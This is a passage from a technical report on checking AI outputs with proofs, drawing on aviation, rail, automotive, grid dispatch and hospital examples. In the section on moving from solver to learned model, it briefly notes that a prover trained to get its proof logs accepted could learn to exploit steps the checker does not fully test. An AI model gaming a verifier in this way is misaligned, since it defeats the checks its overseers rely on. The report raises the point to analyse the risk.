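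Refusals may therefore cluster on hard or unfamiliar cases, and an average value of r can hide this. Britain's air traffic failure of 28 August 2023 shows what happens when a fallback is too small for the load. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that contained the code DVL, which stands for both Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software confused the two and calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it. It then shut itself down, as designed, to keep corrupt data from reaching the controllers.

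Staff could still enter flight plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 in a busy period. The fallback was safe, and nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. But the disruption affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million.

The software was testing whether a result was plausible, which is much simpler than checking a proof, but proof systems also need enough fallback capacity. If 800 plans arrive each hour and staff can enter 60 by hand, they can cope with a refusal rate of up to 7.5%. They would have had no trouble if the software had set aside only the one plan it could not process. If refusals rose to 20% on an unusual day, 160 plans an hour would need manual entry, and each refusal would cause longer delays as the queue grew.

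### If a solver exists, why use a model?

An ordinary solver can find the best answer to packing and set-cover problems without training. A model is worth adding only if it saves more time than the predictions and checks take. Li and Hai found no measurable gain on standard set-cover problems that a modern solver finishes in seconds. Of 40 much harder problems, the solver ran out of time on 31. On the nine that it solved both with and without verified pruning, pruning made it 13.7 times as fast on average. However, a fixed rule, not the trained model, chose what to discard in these timing tests, so they don't show how much of the saving needs machine learning.

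The same comparison applies when the fallback is a person. In the dose-scheduling example, the model with proofs costs £16 per output, including £10 of remaining expected harm, while a clinician doing all the work would cost £100. If the clinician charged £10, the hospital would do better without the model.

A familiar solver can also be wrong. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports tests in which proof logging showed that solvers had wrongly labelled solutions as the best possible. Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, did this nine times on four problems, and another solver, Exact SCIP, gave four wrong results. Users who need certainty, such as a grid operator falling back on its existing solver, may therefore want proofs from conventional software too.

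### A second model, a repeated calculation or a human reviewer

Repeating a calculation catches random faults but not mistakes in the method. The air traffic system had a backup that took over as soon as the main system shut down. The backup processed the same flight plan in the same way and failed too. Both systems had shut down within about 20 seconds of receiving the plan.

Checking with a different model gives more protection, but less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose two models are each wrong on 1% of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. If their errors were independent, they would agree on a wrong answer about once in 30,000 questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of such questions, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third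 expected by chance. At that rate, if the second model also fails on half of the questions the first gets wrong, they will agree on a wrong answer about once in 333 questions. The paper also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. No method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed when all of them are wrong (Chen, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, 2026). On one mathematics test, all 67 models failed on 5.2% of the questions, more than twice the rate expected from the correlations between pairs of models.

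When software engineers had separate teams write the same program and took a majority vote of the results, the programs often failed on the same inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tried this method with programs written by language models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent errors would have allowed.

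A model's output can mislead the person reviewing it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions were error-free. In a study of 27 radiologists described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a wrong suggestion cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The AI product was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures may not apply to everyday practice.

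A second person doesn't always help either. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* linked double-checking to a 30% lower risk of missed doses, but it also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that double-checking medicines is better than a single check. One reason may be that the checks are often not independent. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, some are closer to confirming what a colleague has already said. Better models could make human review harder still, because their errors would be rarer and people are especially likely to miss rare errors, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes, whereas lapses in concentration don't affect a program that checks proofs.

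Better review methods help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT, some of it wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal based on three other models' ratings of each suggestion. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

None of these methods gives a proven limit on the chance of accepting a wrong output, but unlike a proof, they don't need a formal specification. For example, a reviewer may notice that a child looks too small for the recorded weight. In the treatment example, a second model that prevented 30% of the harm would save £30 per output, six times as much as the dose proof. The proof is the better choice for dose schedules, where it covers 90% of the harm and other checks make the same mistakes as the model.

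### Does the need peak where specifications are missing?

The most harmful errors are often in diagnosis and other judgements that no checker can test. Experience with industrial control systems also suggests that specifications are a weak point. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* summarizes an analysis by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) of 34 incidents. Inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of them, while design and implementation accounted for 15%. The analysis dates from 1995, but HSE still considered its findings valid in *Out of control* (2003).

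A proof against the written specification could have prevented some of the incidents caused by design and implementation, but not those caused by an inadequate specification. If it had prevented all of the 15%, and every incident had done equal harm, d would have been at least 0.15. With the other figures from the hospital example, such a proof would avoid £15 of harm for £6.

A narrow specification can therefore be worth having, especially when errors are very costly. The smallest value of d at which a proof pays is

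d = (c + r·f) / (p·h).

In the hospital example, this is 6%. If each error did £10 million of harm instead of £100,000, the figure would be 0.06%, and the dose proof would easily pay for itself even when the model also chose the treatment. But 95% of the expected harm would remain, so the proof would not make the system safe.

The proof might also make people less careful about what it doesn't cover. If seeing "proved" on a treatment plan led staff to miss more wrong diagnoses, a rise of just over 5% in the remaining harm would cancel the benefit of the dose proof. The trials with physicians make this a reasonable worry, although none of them tested outputs that came with proofs. A hospital could reduce the risk by stating beside each plan exactly what the checker has established, such as "dose within limit; diagnosis not checked".

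## How certification and safety cases could use a checked output

A proof is more useful to a hospital or a railway if the regulator accepts it in place of other required work. This is called *certification credit*. Engineers who build aircraft, cars and signalling systems can already get this credit for the outputs of ordinary software. Their standards let them use a program that nobody has shown to be reliable, as long as they have a reliable way to check its output.

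### Tool qualification in aviation

Aircraft developers use many software *tools* that do not run on the aircraft, including code generators, which turn a design into flight software, and checking programs, which test that software for mistakes. Faulty tools can introduce errors into the flight software or fail to detect them. Section 12.2 of DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, therefore sets out when developers must *qualify* a tool, which means showing it is reliable enough for its task. A companion standard, DO-330, describes how.

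*AMC 20-115D* (2017), a guidance document from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), treats DO-178C as one acceptable way to comply with the airworthiness rules for software. A developer may propose another way, but that way must provide an equivalent level of software safety and needs the agency's approval.

According to AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a tool needs qualification when it automates, eliminates or reduces some required work and nobody verifies its output. There are five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on how the developer uses the tool and on how much harm the flight software could do. Software at level A could contribute to a catastrophic failure, while software at level D could have only minor effects. *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards* gives the full scheme:

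| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes part of the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks something, and its results also replace other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only checks something | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At level A, a developer can therefore save a lot of work by checking a generator's output instead of qualifying the generator. Pothon (2015) gives an example in *Dissimilar tools*. A generator that writes level A source code from a design model needs TQL-1 if nobody verifies the code. Suppose the developer adds a second, separately built generator, which writes its own version of the code from the same model, and a program that compares the two versions. The second generator and the comparison program together form a checker. Only the first generator's code goes into the aircraft, so the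 checker can miss an error but cannot insert one. The checker needs only TQL-5, and the first generator needs no qualification.

TQL-5 takes less work because the developer has to define what the tool must do and test that it does it, but does not need records of how the tool was built. The two generators must also be unlikely to make the same mistake. For example, they must not share code libraries or be able to alter each other's output.

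Pothon's checker has to generate the code again, but a certificate can make the checker much simpler. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017), written for NASA, studies this option for *model checkers*, programs that determine whether a design can ever reach a forbidden state. In one case study, the team prepared the evidence needed to qualify a model checker called Kind 2 (also described in Wagner and Mebsout, *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*). In another, Kind 2 produced a certificate for its result and a qualified proof checker checked the certificate, so Kind 2 itself did not need qualification.

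### Limits on the credit

A developer gets less certification credit for checking a generator's output than for qualifying the generator. Qualifying a generator includes many tests of the code it writes, so the developer may then be able to skip some tests of the finished software. Pothon finds that a developer who uses an unqualified generator with a checker gets credit for verifying the source code but none for testing. A developer who wants to use the checker's results to drop other work also has to qualify the checker more strictly, at TQL-4 for levels A and B.

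A checker also cannot cover every objective. DO-178C requires source code to implement its requirements, fit the software's architecture and follow coding standards, among other things. Equivalent code from two generators does not by itself establish any of these properties. Both versions could also run too slowly or use too much memory, which is hard to determine from source code. The checker therefore needs a precise statement of what correct code looks like for every permitted design. Pothon warns that this may be harder to write than the requirements for the generator itself.

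Developers have used the approach successfully for configuration files and databases, whose correct contents are easier to define in advance. For code that performs complex functions, they usually need several tools and some manual review. A list of generator settings or drug doses is more like a configuration file than a program, so the approach may also work for outputs of that kind.

Practitioners have not agreed on how far they can rely on the method. The Forum for Aeronautical Software discussed the use of dissimilar tools, but its members could not reach a consensus and it dropped the topic. Pothon recommends settling each case with the certification authority early, and judges the benefits to be "generally very low". This judgement concerns pairs of tools that do the same job and rests largely on how hard it is to build the checker, so it applies less to tasks with short certificates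 and small checkers.

Pothon is stricter still about comparing two unqualified tools. In principle, their agreement earns no credit, because an unqualified tool earns none, however many are used. Authorities have made exceptions for simple jobs such as comparing two files. A developer who asked two language models the same question and cited their agreement as evidence would probably face the same objection.

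### The rules for cars and trains

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, has a similar starting point. According to *Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262*, its tool rules apply when a required safety activity relies on a tool whose relevant outputs nobody fully examines or verifies. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* describes the two ratings the developer then gives the tool. *Tool impact* is whether a malfunction could introduce an error or fail to detect one. *Tool error detection* is how confident the developer can be that the resulting wrong output will be prevented or caught.

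The two ratings determine a tool confidence level. A tool that could cause errors still gets the lowest level, TCL1, if there is high confidence in detecting them. TCL1 tools need no qualification, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA support for ISO 26262 tool qualification*. The rating applies to one use of a tool, so a code generator rated TCL1 in one project may need qualification in another that does not check its output.

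In November 2023, EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 as the European standard for railway software. The new standard, *Railway Applications* (2023) from the European electrical standards committee CENELEC, divides tools into three classes. T1 tools cannot affect the finished software, T2 tools can miss errors in it, and T3 tools can introduce errors into it. A developer who uses a T3 tool on safety-related software needs evidence that the tool's output meets its specification or that someone will detect any failures in the output.

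One permitted form of evidence is a check by an independent tool that works on different principles. CENELEC gives the example of a program that checks the rules for placing *balises*, the devices between the rails that send data to passing trains. In another example, a developer may use an untrusted compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions, if later tests and checks can detect the kinds of errors that a faulty compiler might introduce. Recompiling the code requires repeating all the checks on the new version.

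| Field | When the producer needs no qualification | What supports the check |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (DO-178C) | The developer verifies its output against all applicable objectives | A qualified checking tool, human review or both |
| Road vehicles (ISO 26262) | There is high confidence in preventing or detecting its errors | An argument for that confidence |
| Trains (EN 50716) | The developer can show that failures in the output will come to light | For example, a checker based on different principles |

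### Proof-log checking in rail

Railway signalling provides a close precedent for proofs that accompany individual outputs. An *interlocking* is a control system that prevents dangerous combinations of signals and points, such as green lights for two trains approaching each other on one track. Siemens programs some interlockings in ladder logic, a graphical language in which each "rung" calculates a yes-or-no value. Bryant, Setzer and colleagues, in *Applying Verified Z3 Proof Checking to Ladder Logic Verification of Railway Interlockings*, describe a checker that Swansea University developed with the company. The process has four steps:

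1. A tool translates the interlocking program into logical formulas and adds the opposite of a safety rule, for example "two opposing signals are green at the same time".
2. Z3, a widely used solver, searches for values that make all the formulas true. Such values would describe a possible violation of the rule.
3. If no such values exist, Z3 records its reasoning in a *proof log*.
4. The checker tests each step in the log. The interlocking goes on to physical testing only if both Z3 and the checker succeed.

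The paper gives a small example of a single track with a passing loop. A signal may turn green only if the points are set correctly and the opposing signal is red. The safety rule can be tested by assuming that two opposing signals are both green. Since the first is green, the second must be red, which contradicts the assumption. Z3's log for the whole example has 34 steps. Nine state the assumptions, 18 break complicated formulas into simple "either–or" statements, and seven derive new statements by showing that their opposites lead to a contradiction.

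The checker also worked on a real interlocking with 75,000 yes-or-no variables and 12,000 rungs. Siemens's verification tool first tries an inductive proof, which shows that no cycle of the program can turn a safe state into an unsafe one. If that fails, it uses bounded model checking, which checks the program for a limited number of cycles.

| Method | Logs checked | Steps in each log | Average checking time |
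|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive verification | 6 | About 29,000 | 2 minutes 50 seconds |
| Bounded model checking | 13 | More than 500,000 | 7 hours 50 minutes |

The checker accepted all 19 logs. Even an eight-hour wait is acceptable here, because engineers check a design before installing it and conventional testing takes weeks.

The checker is only partly verified. Bryant and colleagues used the proof assistant Rocq to prove that it correctly checks the steps that derive new statements, and generated the working program from the verified definitions. They also proved a method for checking the steps that break up formulas, but only in a separate prototype written in Agda. The program that processed the industrial logs does not yet check those steps fully. Verifying the translation from ladder logic into formulas is a long-term goal. If this translation left out a rung, Z3 could produce a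 valid proof about the wrong interlocking. The developers want the checker to become part of a process certified at safety integrity level (SIL) 4, the highest level, but this has not happened yet.

UNIFE's *PROVER Technology AB*, an entry in a rail industry catalogue, reports that the inspection company TÜV NORD certified Prover Certifier, a commercial tool, as a T2 tool for SIL 4 projects. Pete Duggan, a chief engineer at Siemens, described its use on a British project in the magazine *Rail Engineer*. Tools without any safety rating generated the interlocking data and tests. Siemens then ran several consistency checks on the data before using Prover Certifier to test it against the safety requirements.

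For an overseas metro, engineers tested three versions of the data conventionally and the fourth only with the proof tool. Duggan expected the tool to replace conventional testing of the signalling principles for later changes too. Pothon considered this kind of credit unavailable for an unqualified generator in aviation. But writing usable requirements took years. A first attempt in 2001 failed partly because rules that seemed clear to signalling engineers were too imprecise for a proof. Duggan also warns that the proof does not cover any safety requirement that was left out.

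### From a solver to a learned model

Z3 is a conventional solver, not a machine-learning model, but the checker tests the steps in the log, so its guarantee would be the same if a neural network had written them. Such a check would be especially useful for a model that its developer often retrains, because CENELEC requires a justification for each new version of a T2 or T3 tool. A sound check of every output could supply much of that justification.

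However, the unfinished parts of the Swansea checker would be more dangerous with a learned prover than with Z3. A bug in Z3 might occasionally produce a faulty step of a kind that the checker does not fully test, but a model trained to get its logs accepted could learn to produce such steps regularly.

The precedent also comes from an unusually suitable task, because signalling rules have yes-or-no answers and engineers have written many of them down. A solver already finds the proofs, so a learned model would be useful only if it were faster or succeeded on harder cases.

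Timing is another difference. An interlocking design stays the same after the check, and engineers can wait a day for the result. A model that recommends drug doses or controls a generator produces new outputs all the time, and each may need a proof within seconds.

### When the model runs in operation

Under CENELEC's standard, a tool that contributes to the system's functions after installation counts as software, so it has to meet the software requirements instead of the tool rules. A developer could therefore design an interlocking with an unqualified model and then check the design, but the tool rules would not cover a model that sets signals while trains are running.

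A checker in the working system also needs protection from the model. If components with different integrity levels run together, CENELEC requires the developer to treat them all as having the highest level, unless evidence shows that the less trusted ones cannot interfere with the others. The model must not be able to change the checker's data or use so much processor time that the checker finishes too late. Running the checker on a separate computer is one way to provide this evidence.

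*Runtime assurance* is an established way to build such a system. Its best-known form is computer scientist Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, which is the basis of the "black-box simplex" design mentioned earlier. A complex controller that nobody can verify proposes actions, a monitor checks whether they are safe, and a simple, verified backup takes over when they are not. The monitor must switch to the backup early enough for it to prevent harm.

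A car travelling at 20 metres a second towards a parked lorry needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop if the backup slows it at 5 metres per second squared. If the monitor decides every half second, the car travels 10 metres between decisions at that speed. With 55 metres left, the monitor can let the controller maintain the car's speed, because 45 metres will remain at the next decision. At 45 metres it has to start the backup, because another half second would leave only 35. The monitor needs to prove only that the next half second will leave enough room to stop.

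*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) extends this design. In an earlier version for automated cars, a simple laser-based detector looked for obstacles that the car's learned system had missed. The detector was guaranteed to find any obstacle that was tall enough for its distance, and that distance also determined a maximum safe speed. But this backup system could only brake to a stop, and it sometimes did so for objects in another lane.

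In the extension, if the learned controller proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer returns the rule it broke and the controller proposes another. If the new proposal also fails, the backup takes over. Bansal and colleagues prove that this preserves safety, because every proposal has to pass the same sound check and the backup is always available. Repeated attempts cannot get an unsafe action through this check, as they could with the probabilistic checker discussed earlier.

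The safety layer may also use the learned system's lane detection to decide whether an obstacle is in the car's path. Designers normally avoid letting the trusted part of a system depend on an untrusted part, but Bansal and colleagues show that the guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if lane detection is correct and neither detector uses the other's output.

If both detectors fail, the extension is riskier than the earlier design. The table uses invented values for three probabilities: a 0.2 chance that a lane error leads directly to unsafe driving (f₁), a 0.5 chance that a missed obstacle does (f₂), and a 0.4 chance that a lane error misleads the safety layer (f₃).

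| System | Chance of unsafe driving when both detectors fail | With the invented values |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 60% |
| Earlier design | f₁ | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 36% |

Bansal and colleagues argue that the extension adds no new kind of failure, since a car needs correct lane detection anyway. This argument seems too generous. Suppose the learned system misses a parked car ahead and places it in the next lane. The earlier design would brake, but the extension would only release the accelerator. In the main experiment, one neural network supplied both lane and obstacle information from the same sensors, so the two errors might well occur together. The guarantee also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles. The team tested the two directions of communication separately, in different simulators.

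### A safety case for one output

Where no standard gives credit for a checked output, a developer can argue for it in a *safety case*. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, quote a common definition that begins "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument's conclusion is that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. In work for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the safety argument implicit in DO-178C. They found that it relies heavily on the system requirements, a separate safety process and the integrity of data, and that the reasons linking evidence to conclusions were often hard to identify. They thought an approach based on explicit cases was feasible.

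Consider again the hypothetical drug with a dose limit, now given to a child by an automatic pump. The conclusion to establish is that the system will not give the child an overdose. It follows from five claims:

1. **Valid specification.** Any dose that meets the written limits is not an overdose for a child with the recorded details.
2. **True inputs.** The recorded weight, identity and earlier doses are correct.
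3. **Sound checker.** The checker accepts only doses that meet the written limits.
4. **Proof bound to this output.** The pump gives exactly the dose that the checker accepted, to the same child, at the approved time and only once.
5. **Safe fallback.** If no accepted proof arrives in time, the alternative does not cause an overdose either.

The first four claims cover accepted doses, and the fifth covers all other cases. The table lists evidence for each, with invented failure rates.

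| Claim | Evidence | Chance of failure per output |
|---|---|---|
| Valid specification | Clinical data, pharmacists' review and a search for harmful schedules that pass | 1 in 100,000 |
| True inputs | Scale calibration, second weighings, wristband scans and audits of records | 1 in 10,000 |
| Sound checker | A computer-checked proof of the program and tests of its hardware | 1 in 8.4 million |
| Proof bound to this output | A digital signature covering the child, drug, dose and time, and tests of the pump | 1 in a million |
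| Safe fallback | Staffing records, drills and measured error rates | 1 in 20,000 |

The fallback figure assumes that 5% of outputs have no accepted proof and that a pharmacist makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 such cases. The five chances add up to about 1 in 6,200, which is an upper limit on the overall risk even if failures tend to happen together. A perfect checker would hardly change the total, but halving the input errors would reduce it to about 1 in 9,000. A developer who has a sound checker should therefore usually spend any further money on another part of the case.

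The claim about binding is easy to overlook because it concerns what happens after the check. A valid proof for yesterday's dose does not justify giving the same dose again today. The signature should also identify the versions of the specification and the checker, so the pump can reject a proof based on an outdated limit.

Checked outputs could avoid some of the difficulties that AI creates for ordinary safety cases. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and that an outside supplier may update a model in ways the system owner can't control. In the dose example, an update would leave the first four claims unchanged as long as the model could not affect the inputs, checker or pump, but the update could still undermine the fallback claim. If the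 new model proved only 70% of its outputs instead of 95%, pharmacists would have six times as many cases to handle.

The hospital therefore has to keep testing its assumptions. UL 4600, a safety standard for automated vehicles, includes *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements tied to individual claims in a safety case. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a way to update confidence in a claim from such measurements. With r observations that support a claim and s that contradict it, they calculate

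belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

If a second weighing agreed with the record for 998 of 1,000 children, belief that the recorded weight is right would be 0.996, and disbelief and uncertainty would each be 0.002. Herd and Heinemann's rule raises confidence gradually while an indicator stays within its limit and cuts it immediately after a violation. They chose this quick response over an exact statistical update, and demonstrated the rule only on simulated detection of traffic cones. For the hospital, useful indicators would include the rate of wrong weights, the share of outputs without a proof and the time pharmacists take to deal with those outputs.

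### Rules for learned components

Rail standards are beginning to address machine learning directly. The April 2026 draft amendment to CENELEC's *Railway Applications* notes that tools in all three classes can use AI. It adds no technical requirements, but advises developers to record the versions of any changing models and data that a tool relies on. The draft fits the precedent of the proof logs, in which an untrusted tool writes a proof about an existing design and a separate checker tests it. CENELEC's members had until June 2026 to comment, and publication is planned for April 2027.

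The draft is much more cautious about learned software that runs in operation. It lists four problems that engineers cannot yet be confident of solving: training data may be incomplete, nobody can see how much of the trained software a test has covered, the model may have learned the wrong function, and small changes to an input may make it give a wrong output. A sound checker would reduce the danger from all four, because it would reject a wrong output whatever the cause. But CENELEC observes that machine learning is most useful where engineers cannot state the requirements fully in formal logic. In those cases, a checker can cover only part of the task.

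Guidance in other sectors allows output checks but does not specify how much credit they receive. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety across industries, can help engineers design supervisory systems around AI components. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements ISO 26262 with guidance on AI and covers the use of assurance arguments. In aviation, EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning concentrates on the quality of data and training. Where too much risk remains, it suggests extra protection, such as monitoring a model's outputs and switching to a conventional backup.

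The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state the relevant accuracy figures in the instructions and make it possible for a human overseer to disregard or reverse an output. The Act also names backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. It does not require a proof for each output, but a checked output with a safe fallback could help a provider meet these requirements. The provider would still have to report the model's accuracy.

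The Act's original timetable applied its high-risk rules from August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring and safety components in the electricity supply, and from August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Health regulators and bank supervisors also have their own rules. Most of the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to aircraft, cars and trains, but lawmakers are supposed to take them into account when they write the rules for each sector.

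## Power grids and automated vehicles

A grid operator needs new generator settings every few minutes and an automated car needs a new plan several times a second, which leaves little time to prove each output correct. But both tasks suit proofs of individual outputs in one respect, because physics and written limits determine much of what makes an output acceptable. Linear programming also provides a short certificate that a given use of power stations is the cheapest.

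### Dispatch and prices

*Economic dispatch* is the problem of meeting the demand for electricity at the lowest cost, within the limits of the generators and the lines. Suppose two generators can each supply up to 100 megawatts (MW). The first costs 20 per megawatt-hour, the second costs 50, and customers need 150 MW for the next hour. The cheapest plan runs the first generator at its limit and takes the other 50 MW from the second, which costs

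100 × 20 + 50 × 50 = 4,500.

The answer is obvious with two generators, but not with 1,445 generators and 16,049 lines, as in the largest grid discussed below.

In a *linear program*, the cost and the limits are all sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers. Every linear program has a paired problem, its *dual*, whose solutions give lower bounds on the cost. For dispatch, the dual's variables are a power price and a *scarcity price* for each generator's limited capacity. For each generator, the power price minus the scarcity price must not exceed the generator's cost. For example, the power price could be 49 per megawatt-hour, with a scarcity price of 29 for the first generator and zero for the second. These prices meet the condition because 49 − 29 = 20, which equals the first generator's cost, and 49 − 0 = 49, which is below the second's cost of 50.

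These prices prove that no plan can cost less than 4,450. Let p₁ and p₂ be the outputs of the two generators. Since p₁ + p₂ = 150 and p₁ is at most 100,

20p₁ + 50p₂ ≥ 20p₁ + 49p₂ = 49 × 150 − 29p₁ ≥ 7,350 − 2,900 = 4,450.

The argument applies to every possible plan. A power price of 50 and a scarcity price of 30 give a better bound of 7,500 − 3,000 = 4,500, which is exactly the cost of the cheapest plan. By the *strong duality* theorem, the best bound equals the lowest cost whenever both problems have solutions. A plan can therefore be proved optimal by giving a set of prices whose bound equals its cost.

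A near match is also useful. Suppose a model proposes 98 MW from the first generator and 52 MW from the second, at a cost of 4,560, and supplies prices that give a lower bound of 4,450. The lowest possible cost lies between these figures, so the plan costs at most 110 more than necessary. This *certified gap* is about 2.5% of the bound. The plan actually costs only 60 more than necessary, or 1.3%, but a user would have to solve the problem to know that. The remaining 50 of the gap comes from the imperfect prices. An operator with a tolerance of 2% would therefore reject the plan even though its true excess cost is within that tolerance.

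### Two networks and a solver

Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, built a dispatch system around this gap. An *optimization proxy* is a neural network that imitates a solver. Proxies take milliseconds and are usually accurate, but earlier studies found that a proxy with an average gap below 1% could have a gap above 100% in its worst case. The new system uses two networks, one for the plan and one for the prices, and handles each demand case in four steps:

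1. The networks predict a plan and a set of prices.
2. Fixed formulas adjust both predictions so that they obey their constraints.
3. The program calculates the certified gap.
4. If the gap is within the user's tolerance, the program returns the plan. Otherwise a conventional solver works out the case from scratch.

The second step is necessary because a plan that doesn't meet demand can look misleadingly cheap, and prices that break their conditions prove nothing. Suppose the first network's raw prediction is 97.5 MW and 40 MW, 12.5 MW short of demand. The generators have 62.5 MW of unused capacity between them, so the formula raises each one's output by a fifth of its unused capacity. That adds 0.5 MW and 12 MW, which gives the plan of 98 MW and 52 MW.

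The second network predicts only the power price and some prices for the lines. The formula then sets each generator's scarcity price to the amount by which the power price exceeds the generator's cost, or to zero if it doesn't. If the network predicted an absurd power price of 90, the scarcity prices would be 70 and 40, and the bound would be 13,500 − 7,000 − 4,000 = 2,500. This bound is true but far too low, so the gap would be wide and the case would go to the solver. A bad prediction wastes time but cannot get an expensive plan accepted. The plan is the output, the prices are the certificate, and both networks are outside the trusted base.

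Because the gap can be computed without knowing the right answer, Klamkin and colleagues could also train the networks to reduce it directly, without solving any training cases first. They generated 20,480 new demand cases in each of 5,000 rounds, about 100 million in all. For users with a 1% tolerance, they also tried a second kind of training that ignores cases already within 1% and concentrates on the rest.

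### Speed and tolerance

Klamkin and colleagues tested the system on three grids modelled on the European transmission network. Each test had 240,000 new demand cases, enough to simulate every hour of one day under 10,000 scenarios. The neural networks ran on one NVIDIA H200 graphics processor. The baseline was HiGHS, an open-source solver, with its work divided perfectly among 24 conventional processors. The table shows the whole system's speedup over this baseline, including the cases it sent to the solver.

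| Grid | Training | 0.5% tolerance | 1% tolerance | 2% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 nodes | Whole gap | 168 | 589 | 1,646 |
| 1,354 nodes | 1% target | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 2,869 nodes | Whole gap | 109 | 333 | 1,673 |
| 2,869 nodes | 1% target | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 nodes | Whole gap | 82 | 707 | 959 |
| 9,241 nodes | 1% target | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

These figures show roughly how often the system fell back on the solver. On the largest grid, the solver took 711 seconds for all 240,000 cases and the networks took 0.64 seconds, so the speedup could not exceed about 1,100 times. The system reached that limit at a 2% tolerance, which means it sent almost no cases to the solver. At 1%, the best result implies that about 40 cases went to the solver, if those cases took an average time to solve. At 0.5%, about 1% of cases went to the solver.

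On the smallest grid, networks trained for the 1% target gave a speedup of only 1.9 at a tolerance of 0.5%, which implies that the solver had to handle about half of the cases. Training had not rewarded the networks for improving a plan once its gap was below 1%, so a user who later wanted a stricter tolerance would have to retrain them.

Part of the speedup comes from comparing a powerful graphics processor with 24 conventional processors. But the baseline was already about 250 times as fast on the largest grid as a more usual formulation, because it considered a line's limit only after a draft plan had exceeded it.

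The speedup matters mainly for large batches. The solver's 711 seconds come to about 0.07 seconds of one processor's time per case, so an operator who needs one plan every five minutes would gain almost nothing. A planner who runs hundreds of thousands of cases would gain more, but training for the largest grid took 70 minutes and each batch saves less than 12, so the system saves time overall only from the sixth batch.

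### What the gap leaves out

The certificate limits the cost of a plan but does not prove that the grid is secure. In this model the line limits are *soft*, meaning that a plan may overload a line if its cost includes a penalty of 150,000 per unit of overload. Soft limits ensure that any plan that meets demand has a valid cost, but they also let a plan with a small overload pass the check. For example, if the cheapest plan costs 15 million and overloads nothing, a tolerance of 1% allows 150,000 of extra cost, enough for a full unit of overload.

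A stricter checker could easily deal with this by rejecting any plan with an overload above zero and sending it to the solver, since the program already calculates the overload on every line. Klamkin and colleagues did not measure how many more cases the solver would then have to handle. At times of very high demand, even the best plan may overload some lines.

The other omissions are harder to fix. The model uses a linear approximation of power flow that leaves out voltages and energy losses in the lines. It also doesn't require the grid to survive the sudden loss of a line or a generator. Because the specification is complete only for this simplified problem, a plan with a certified gap of zero could still be unsafe to use on the real grid.

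The solver's answers also need checking, because well-known solvers wrongly labelled solutions as the best possible in the tests described earlier. The solver returns prices along with each plan, so the same gap calculation can test the plan with almost no extra work.

### The full alternating-current problem

Real grids carry alternating current, and operators must keep the voltage at every node within limits. They must also manage *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work but strongly affects voltages. The equations that link voltages and power multiply unknowns together. As a result, a mixture of two acceptable plans may be unacceptable, and the best bound from a dual problem may be lower than the cost of the best plan. The cheapest plan is therefore not guaranteed to have a short certificate.

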